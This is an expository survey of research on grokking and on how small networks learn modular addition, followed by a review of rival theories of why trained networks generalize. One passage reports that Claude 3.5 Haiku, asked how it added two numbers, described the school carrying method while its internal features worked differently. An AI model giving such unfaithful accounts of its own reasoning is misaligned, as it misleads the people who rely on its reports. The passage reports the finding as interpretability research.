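Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. With modulus P, the clock has P hours, numbered from 0 to P − 1. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It trains on part of the table of sums and is then tested on the rest.

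Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that networks can generalize on such tables long after fitting their training examples. They trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps but showed little sign of generalizing before step 100,000. It took about a million steps to get nearly all of the other examples right. They called this late jump grokking. The delay is longest when the training data are barely sufficient. On one task, with 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing another 1 percent lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rise together.

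The experiments with random labels showed that the same architecture can memorize or generalize, depending on the data. In grokking, a single network first memorizes and then generalizes on the same data, and its training accuracy does not reveal the change.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data. From the weights they reconstructed this algorithm:

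1. Place each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = k × 360°/P, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which a similar identity produces from the results of step 2. The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value.
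4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

We can try this on an ordinary clock. With frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0, and its sine is (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock.

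With this frequency alone, the neighboring hours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. With frequency 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so neighboring hours are far apart.

| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 12 or 6 | 11 or 7 | 10 or 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score, frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
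| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Removing parts of the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the waves in its weights by removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, a method called ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70 percent. The neurons influence the scores through ten main directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. The account is less exact for individual neurons, but 433 of the 512 closely followed one frequency.

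Once the researchers knew which five frequencies the network used, they could measure how much of the algorithm existed at each point in training. They calculated a restricted loss using only those frequencies, and an excluded loss on the training data using everything else. The excluded loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorized answers. It fell along with the training loss until pass 1,400. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it rose while the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was replacing memorized answers with the algorithm, although training and test loss hardly changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, and test accuracy jumped.

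So the jump was the end of a gradual process. But nobody could have used these measures to forecast the jump, because nobody knew the five frequencies until the run was over. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when a network will grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and apply them retroactively.

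The survey also describes an account of grokking that did make predictions. In 2023 Varma and co-authors explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one, in which weight decay favors whichever needs smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the generalizing mechanism needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. At some critical size of training set, the two need equally large weights. Varma and co-authors predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on a small enough part of the data, and that training sets near the critical size would produce only partial generalization, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

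Grokking also occurs outside modular arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. The algorithm for modular addition therefore can't explain grokking in general, though knowing it made the stages of one case visible. The role of weight decay also varies. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularization, while Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay.

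### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the name Clock to the algorithm above and found another, the Pizza, in similar networks. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 10 + 5, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 225°, which is half of 300° + 150°. Doubling this angle gives 450°, or 3 o'clock again. Neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily compute absolute values, which are all the doubling requires, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do.

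Averaging cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The further apart two numbers are on the clock, the lower the correct answer's score should be. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they isolated single circles in it, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The network compensated for the weakness by combining circles. One circle alone gave 32.8 percent accuracy, and three gave 91.4 percent.

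The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Strong attention favored the Clock, and greater width favored the Pizza. Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for later study.

### Other groups, and an attempt at unification

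Mathematicians call a set with an operation like clock addition a group. The ways to reorder five objects also form a group, where the operation is doing one reordering after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) proposed that networks learn every group operation by a generalized version of the Clock, which represents the elements of the group as matrices and multiplies them. The formula for this generalized Clock explained 95 to 99 percent of the variance in the output scores for modular addition, but only 46 to 68 percent for the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, and 59 percent in one network trained on reorderings.

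McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and co-authors then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different algorithm, based on cosets. On a clock, a coset is a set of hours that all leave the same remainder when divided by some number. For example, 2, 5, 8 and 11 all leave 2 when divided by 3. Two groups of researchers had reverse-engineered networks for the same task and reached incompatible accounts.

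McCracken and colleagues think that cosets can also reconcile the accounts of modular addition. The Chinese remainder theorem lets us replace a sum on a 12-hour clock with two sums on smaller clocks. To add 10 and 5, we first take their remainders after division by 3, which are 1 and 2 and add up to 0 on a three-hour clock. Their remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3 on a four-hour clock. The only hour with remainders of 0 and 3 is 3 o'clock. A modulus such as 113 is prime and can't be split this way, but a neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together determine it. In their view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of doing this.

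Almost any two algorithms look alike if we describe them generally enough, so a unification has to rule something out. This one predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts in trained networks matched this prediction. But McCracken and colleagues don't know why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, while networks with an extra layer or a trainable embedding learn only a handful.

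Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks and found that the signals entering its neurons formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza, not the circle expected of a Clock. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues are still valid, because they concern the waves in the output, while the dispute is about how earlier parts of the network produce those waves. A mechanistic account can thus be right about one stage of a computation and wrong about another. Both 2025 papers assume that first-layer neurons follow simple waves, so their theorems don't apply to networks whose first-layer neurons behave differently.

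### Deriving the algorithm from training

Reverse-engineering alone doesn't explain why training produces waves when other weights would fit the table equally well. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves from a general principle. As weight decay shrinks to zero, the weights that minimize the training objective approach those with the largest worst-case margin for their size, where the margin is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. Morwani and colleagues proved that when a network has one hidden layer of at least 4(P − 1) neurons that square their input, these largest-margin weights give every neuron a single frequency and include every possible frequency.

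Using all the frequencies gives the network a larger margin for the same total weight. On a clock with seven hours, frequencies 1 and 2 together give the correct answer a margin of 1.6 over the highest-scoring wrong answer, or 0.8 per frequency. Adding frequency 3 gives every wrong answer the same score and increases the margin to 3.5, or about 1.2 per frequency.

For a modulus of 113, the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. The transformer has a different design, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. The proof also assumes a slightly unusual form of weight decay and training on the complete addition table, which leaves no new sums to generalize to. It identifies the best solution but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

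Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied how the network changes during training instead. If all weights start very small, learning in a two-layer network alternates between two stages. In the first, neurons that contribute almost nothing to the output each turn towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error, and the loss barely changes. In the second, one of these neurons grows quickly, the loss drops, and the active neurons adjust to one another. This changes the remaining error, and the cycle repeats.

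For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number as a fixed pattern of values shifted by that many places. Their theory predicts that a network learns the waves in this pattern one at a time, strongest first. Each drop in the loss is proportional to the square of the wave's strength, and the estimated minimum wait before the drop is inversely proportional to the cube. They tested this with a modulus of 20 and a pattern of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The drops should be in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, and halving the strength should make the minimum wait eight times longer, other things being equal. The network learned the waves in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched the training run.

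In the usual setup every number is a separate symbol, which makes all the waves equally strong, so the random initial weights determine which frequencies the network learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified two-layer network that the frequencies compete within each neuron. The winning frequency starts out strong, and its input and output waves are already nearly aligned. This could explain why networks trained by Chughtai and co-authors for the modulus 113 settled on frequencies 16, 30 and 56 in one run and 11, 12 and 18 in another.

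These derivations turn a description of one network into a prediction about a class of networks. Nanda and colleagues could report which frequencies their transformer used, but could not have predicted the effect of a different encoding. With Kunin and colleagues' theory, one can change the strengths of the waves and calculate the new order of learning before training. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) proves a more general theorem about training from tiny weights, with modular addition as a corollary.

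The class is still narrow. Kunin and colleagues' theory covers only two-layer networks, and their proof that it matches gradient descent covers only a simpler case than modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that some earlier theory writes the weights as waves from the start, which assumes part of what it should explain. It tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training examples.

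### Proofs that depend on understanding

Researchers often judge a mechanistic account by whether it seems convincing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs well.

Researchers have proved accuracy guarantees for small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every list proves its exact accuracy, but four numbers from 0 to 63 can form 16.8 million lists. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, in which attention concentrates on the largest number and the network copies it to the output. The proof then only has to show that smaller numbers can't attract enough attention to change the result, which takes far fewer checks. If this account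 of the mechanism is inaccurate, the proof is still valid, but it guarantees a lower accuracy.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy. They also relied on more knowledge of the mechanism, and the guaranteed accuracy was higher when that knowledge matched the network more faithfully. The main obstacle was that real weights deviate slightly from the ideal mechanism in ways that follow no pattern. A short proof must assume the worst case for each deviation, and these worst cases add up over the steps of the computation. This problem would presumably be much greater in a large model.

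These guarantees cover every possible input directly, so unlike the bounds based on compression, they don't involve training data. Such guarantees are possible only when someone can define all the inputs and their correct answers, which nobody can do for photographs or ordinary text.

The same idea exposes gaps in accounts of modular addition. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues' only confirmation that the Pizza network doubles its angles came from running that layer on every input. The 2024 paper replaces this check with an explanation in which each neuron contributes one strip to a numerical estimate of the area under a curve.

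### Tracing circuits in language models

Large language models are much harder to analyze, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), train a substitute for the neurons, made up of many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. To check the graph, they suppress or strengthen features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as expected.

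In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the approximate total while another computed the last digit, 5, which is addition modulo 10. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Kunin and colleagues cite other work that found Fourier features in language models doing arithmetic, so at least one element of the small networks seems to recur in large ones.

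Much remains unexplained. In an 18-layer test model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Each graph covers a single prompt, whereas the algorithm for modular addition covers every possible sum.

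Partly for such reasons, researchers disagree about what to aim for. Simon and colleagues describe a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular problems. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on the modular-addition network, is now in the pragmatic camp. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that their team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering. Anyone who wants a theory needs the case studies to add up, but the pragmatic camp doesn't, since an intervention only has to work on the model at hand.

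### When case studies accumulate

Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic research to biology and their own learning mechanics to physics. Biology accumulates case studies, and a gene studied in fruit flies often has a counterpart in mice because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Two networks trained from separate random weights have no common ancestor, although models fine-tuned from the same base model do. If unrelated networks are alike, the cause must be their data, design or training. Simon and colleagues liken such similarities to convergent evolution, in which different species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

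Networks don't inherit features from one another, so researchers can't assume that a feature found in one will appear in another. Simon and colleagues cite many studies in which networks with different initial weights, designs or even types of data had similar internal representations, and the similarity increased with the networks' size and performance. But they also cite a 2026 finding that this convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

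A sceptic could use modular addition to argue that case studies don't add up to a theory. The frequencies change with the random initial weights, the proposed algorithm changes with the width, and reorderings posed a problem for the generalized Clock. If a task this simple leads to years of dispute, separate accounts of a language model's many abilities could become a catalog that each new model makes out of date.

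The same history also supports a more hopeful answer. Researchers found single-frequency waves in networks with different designs and moduli, and theorists then derived them for a class of two-layer networks. Even the variation between runs became informative once He and colleagues traced it to the initial weights. Reverse-engineering gave theorists something specific to derive, and it added to general knowledge in cases where someone then found the rule that determines when a feature recurs. Nobody has found a rule that explains why deeper networks use fewer frequencies, or one that covers most of the features traced in language models.

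Nanda and colleagues gave a mechanistic account of one small transformer, though researchers dispute the middle steps of that account. Later work made advance predictions about some two-layer networks and gave guarantees for other very small ones. For large language models, researchers have only partial mechanistic accounts of how a model processes single prompts.

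## Rival explanations of why trained networks generalize, and the experiments that test them

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the memorized answers and the algorithm both fitted the training data, so a good fit cannot explain why training ended at the algorithm, which also worked on new sums. Image classifiers pose the same puzzle, because they could fit their training data in a vast number of ways that fail on new images. Researchers have four main explanations of why training usually avoids these failures. The explanations are easy to confuse because one network can match several at once, but they predict different results when researchers change a single condition.

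| Explanation | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|
| Noise in gradient descent selects good solutions | Networks generalize worse if nothing in their training is random |
| Flat minima generalize | Of two networks that fit the data, the one with lower sharpness does better on new data |
| Good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data | Random weights that happen to fit the data generalize about as well as trained ones |
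| Singular learning theory | As data are added, learning switches between solutions at points set by their loss and their "learning coefficient" |

### Training without randomness

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network on small random batches, which put a random error into every step. Many researchers thought that this noise moves the weights out of poor solutions. That would be a form of implicit bias, the part of a network's inductive bias that comes from the training procedure. Implicit bias can arise without noise, as it did when the café network settled on equal weights. Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the separating classifier with the largest margin.

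In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD on CIFAR-10 while computing every gradient from all 50,000 images. Each row from the third onwards adds a change to the row above.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
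| Longer training with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a set limit, which kept training stable. The penalty changes the loss to

loss + (η/4) × average over batches of (length of the batch's gradient)²

Theorists had already derived this expression as an approximation of what SGD minimizes. It favors weights that suit each batch separately, not just the data as a whole.

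These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by making ten altered copies of each image in advance and keeping them fixed. Full-batch training on these copies reached 95.11 percent accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20 percent.

So noise is not necessary for good generalization on CIFAR-10. SGD may still have a bias, because the penalty imitates the average effect of SGD's noise. When Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to SGD, accuracy hardly changed, as we would expect if the noise already has that effect. But the penalty and the higher learning rate together contributed less than 2 percentage points, so most of the network's ability to generalize must come from something else.

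### Rescaling a network to make it sharp

A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little. One argument that flat minima generalize better is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss only a little where the surface is flat. Another is that flat regions give better PAC-Bayes bounds. In 2016 Keskar and co-authors reported that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy.

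In 2017, Dinh and co-authors found a serious problem with the idea that flatter minima generalize better. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron, which multiplies its input by u, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies the result by v. If the network is trained to output 1 for the input 1, with the loss (uv − 1)², the weights u = v = 1 fit perfectly, and so do u = 10 and v = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well. But the sharpness is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first network and about 200 for the second. Deep ReLU networks can be rescaled in the same way, by multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it. Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalizes.

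Defenders of flat minima can reply that ordinary training doesn't produce such lopsided weights. They can also measure sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size, for example by 1 percent. By this measure, both networks in the example have a sharpness of 4.

Andriushchenko and co-authors tested such adaptive measures in 2023 on image classifiers and fine-tuned language models. The measures did not correlate well with generalization and mostly followed training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different source than the training data. There are also theoretical counterexamples. In one, the task is to tell whether two inputs have the same sign. Theorists proved that all the flattest two-layer networks generalize on this task if their neurons only add up weighted inputs, but if each hidden neuron may also add a constant,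 one of the flattest networks fails on every unseen input.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds a counterexample by varying the amount of training data. Networks trained on a large data set also fit any small subset of it, and they generalize better than networks trained on the subset alone. Yet their minima take up less volume on the subset's loss surface. Sharp minima that generalize well therefore exist, but training on little data is unlikely to find them.

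### Drawing weights at random

If solutions that generalize fill most of the weight space that fits the training data, training needs no special preference for them. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this "volume hypothesis" with a method called guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training image correctly, and otherwise tries again. This is feasible only with very little data, because a function that labels 32 images of two classes at random gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion tries.

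Guess-and-check reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's with 2 to 32 training images and a network of more than 10,000 weights. This was surprising because the same network could fit the training images and get all 10,000 test images wrong. But the comparison covered only networks with similar losses after adjusting for the size of their weights, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better.

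Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the initial weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained 2,000 networks to distinguish 0 from 7 with 16 images. When they drew the initial weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8 percent. Weights this large produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network fits the training images, and SGD practically stops. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent, but guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class gets the higher score. SGD also improved nearly all the networks that guess-and-check had found.

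Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks generalized better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check and no better with SGD, which suggests that the architecture was responsible for the effect of depth. That effect depends on the setting, however. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a theoretical study of matrix factorization, proves that guess-and-check generalizes worse as width increases but better as depth increases.

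In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) found much closer agreement in networks trained on 10,000 images to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. They defined a network's function as its answers on 100 test images, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the same design up to a million times and counted how often each function appeared. Drawing random weights until some fit all 10,000 images is infeasible, so they estimated the corresponding probabilities for random weights from the infinite-width limit. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability in both cases. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random weights.

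Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width limit may not describe practical networks. Very wide networks also change their features least during training, so we would expect training to matter least there.

In a later experiment, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) changed the architecture's bias directly. It trained networks on functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. Networks with random weights usually compute simple functions, but this preference is weaker when the weights are large. Networks with larger initial weights generalized much worse when the function to be learned was simple. All the networks did poorly on very complex functions. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only when the data are simple too. It also has to be strong, because the number of functions doubles with each extra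 bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function roughly halves with each bit, random networks will mostly compute complex functions.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They studied networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. They explored the possible weight settings with a random walk rather than by guessing. The walk flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They worked out how many weight settings give each combination from the corrections needed to make all visits equally frequent. One run took 645 hours. The table shows results for their basic design, where "random" is the most common test error among weight settings that fit all the training images.

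| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data are added. On MNIST it fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, but partly because both methods made fewer errors. Random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 MNIST images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothes, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so only this data set clearly shows the two methods converging. Pakman and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yang and co-authors with larger training sets, in which typical weights that fit the training data often did as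 well as SGD or better.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also concerns volume, but its focus is how fast the volume shrinks as we demand a lower loss. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting w of the weights instead of choosing one. The learner multiplies each setting's prior probability by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average −ln p loss on n training examples, then rescales so that the total is 1 to get the posterior.

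The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total before rescaling, so the learner prefers regions with low free energy. Watanabe's expansion for large n is

F ≈ nL₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + terms that do not grow with n

L₀ is the lowest loss in the region, λ is the learning coefficient, and m, the multiplicity, makes a small correction. Both λ and m come from the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of L₀. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives this volume, for small ε, as

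volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The factor e^(−nL) makes weights negligible once their loss exceeds L₀ by much more than 1/n. Setting ε to 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives the terms with λ and m.

If the loss rises as w² around a single weight's best value, it stays below ε across a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. If it rises as w⁴, λ is ¼ and the good region shrinks more slowly as ε falls. A model with d weights, each with its own w² term, has λ = d/2. Networks usually have a smaller λ because changes in some weights can offset changes in others. In the example with u and v, the solutions form a curve, and the loss rises only if the weights leave it, so λ is ½ instead of 1, both at u = v = 1 and at the rescaled point. Unlike sharpness, the learning coefficient does not change when we rescale a network.

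The expansion predicts a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a loss 0.01 above that of a complex solution with λ = 50. Ignoring the smaller terms, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as 0.01n is less than 40 ln n, which holds up to about 43,000 examples. With more data, it prefers the complex one. For large n, and if the model can represent the true source of the data, the Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. A network with many weights can therefore generalize well if its λ is small.

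### Does the Bayesian result apply to gradient descent?

Developers train networks with gradient descent, so singular learning theory explains the networks' success only if gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner the theory describes. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), which argues for the theory, lists this as an open problem.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that if SGD's noise were constant and equally strong in all directions, the network's weights would eventually follow a "tempered" posterior, which counts the data more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does. But Geiping and colleagues cite evidence that the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others.

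*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary random motion. They derive that the weights settle into a tempered posterior that also reflects which regions SGD can reach. The result is local and assumes this steady state exists.

Larsson considers weights that already fit the training data perfectly but keep moving because of noise. Take the loss x⁴y², which is zero whenever x or y is zero. On the line y = 0, noise keeps pushing y slightly away from zero. The loss rises less steeply on either side of this line where x is small, so on average the gradient moves the weights towards x = 0. There they reach the line x = 0, where λ is ¼ instead of ½, and stay on it. The mechanism resembles self-stabilization at the edge of stability. Larsson derives a similar drift for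 a broad class of smooth losses. But the result assumes equal noise in all directions and very small steps, excludes ReLU networks, and concerns the training loss rather than the loss on new data. Larsson also leaves open whether the process converges to the derived limit.

Critics object even to the Bayesian part. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues, denies that the theory explains generalization in neural networks at all. One reason, given by a commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, is that the theory shows that a network's prior strongly favors some solutions, but not that those solutions are good. Another commenter points out that the expansion is most accurate for very large datasets, whereas the puzzle is how networks generalize from relatively few examples.

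The terms that do not grow with n are a particular concern. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that errors at finite n can be enormous because networks have so many weights. Suppose one region is 1 percent wider than another in each of a million directions. Their free energies then differ by about 10,000 even if λ is the same. With a million examples, ln n is only 14, so λ would have to differ by about 700 to outweigh this.

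A defender in the same comments replies that scientists often use such expansions successfully with finite data, and that only experiments can show where they fail. The defender concedes that Bayesian learning is not SGD and that showing generalization is possible doesn't explain why it happens, but still expects to find that the posterior governs much of what SGD does. Hoogland considers singular learning theory the most likely route to a theory of deep learning in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023). A commenter there answers that the theory has yet to predict non-trivial properties of real networks.

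The critics are right that nobody has closed the gap for realistic training. Full-batch experiments make it harder to close the gap by appealing to minibatch noise, since networks trained without that noise generalize almost as well. Mingard and colleagues' comparison offers better support because it doesn't depend on noise. Their networks may favor functions that take up more of weight space because random initial weights are more likely to start near them.

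### Why a good average can hide a failure

Jiang and co-authors (2020) compared many candidate explanations at once. They trained thousands of convolutional networks, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size, and checked whether each of more than 40 complexity measures ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps. Measures based on sharpness did best, whereas several based on the size of the weights ranked the networks the wrong way round.

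An average over many such comparisons can be misleading. Suppose a measure scores +1 when it orders a pair of networks correctly and −1 when it doesn't, and suppose it is always right when we change the width, depth, learning rate or batch size, but always wrong when we change the amount of data. If all five changes are equally common, its average score is 0.6, which looks like good evidence. But if low complexity were the reason networks generalize, the measure should get all five changes right. The spectral norms in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments fail on the amount of data, because they grew as it increased.

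Dziugaite and co-authors therefore proposed in 2020 to judge each measure by its worst result across different kinds of change. No measure they tested was reliable for every kind. A measure can also score well without causing the generalization gap if both depend on the same setting. Adaptive sharpness, for example, varies with the learning rate.

### Seven requirements

In 2020, Pérez and Louis proposed seven requirements for predictions of generalization error, which the table applies to sharpness and volume. For volume, we can use a bound they derived. If random weights fit all n training examples with probability P, a network drawn at random from those that fit has an error of at most roughly ln(1/P)/n. For random labels from two classes, P is about 2^(−n), so the bound is 0.69. This is above the 0.5 error rate of guessing, as it should be, because random labels can't be predicted.

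| The prediction should | Sharpness | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the complexity of the data | Partly: wrong labels lead to smaller minima | Yes: P is far lower for random labels |
| Follow the amount of data | No: solutions from more data can be sharper | Yes, in Pérez and Louis's tests |
| Capture differences between architectures | Unreliable, since rescaling changes it | Partly: it misses the benefit of width under SGD |
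| Capture differences between training methods | Unreliable: it can follow the learning rate instead | No: random draws involve no training |
| Be close to the true error | No: sharpness alone is not an error rate | Non-vacuous in Pérez and Louis's tests |
| Be quick to compute | Yes | Only by approximation |
| Be rigorous | No: flat solutions can fail | For random draws, but not for trained networks |

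Volume does better overall than sharpness, but it fails the requirement that matters most to anyone choosing a training method. Sharpness is easier to compute and sometimes useful, but meets few of the other requirements.

### Which explanations can be true together

The evidence rules out the strongest versions of three explanations. Noise in training is not essential for generalization on CIFAR-10, low sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, and with little data, most solutions that fit the training data generalize much worse than the ones gradient descent finds.

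Weaker versions of these explanations are compatible. The architecture can make simple functions common among random weights, and gradient descent can then be more likely to find the functions that generalize better among those that fit the training data. Noise can contribute to this bias, although a penalty can replace the noise. Singular learning theory is compatible with the volume explanation because λ describes how the volume of a region shrinks, but the two can give different results for which region is larger at a given amount of data. Flatness is a rough local measure of volume.

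The volume explanation provides a generalization guarantee for randomly drawn networks, and in some wide networks it predicts which functions SGD will find. Singular learning theory is an effective theory of Bayesian learning that may also describe gradient descent. Neither gives a mechanistic account of what a network has learned.

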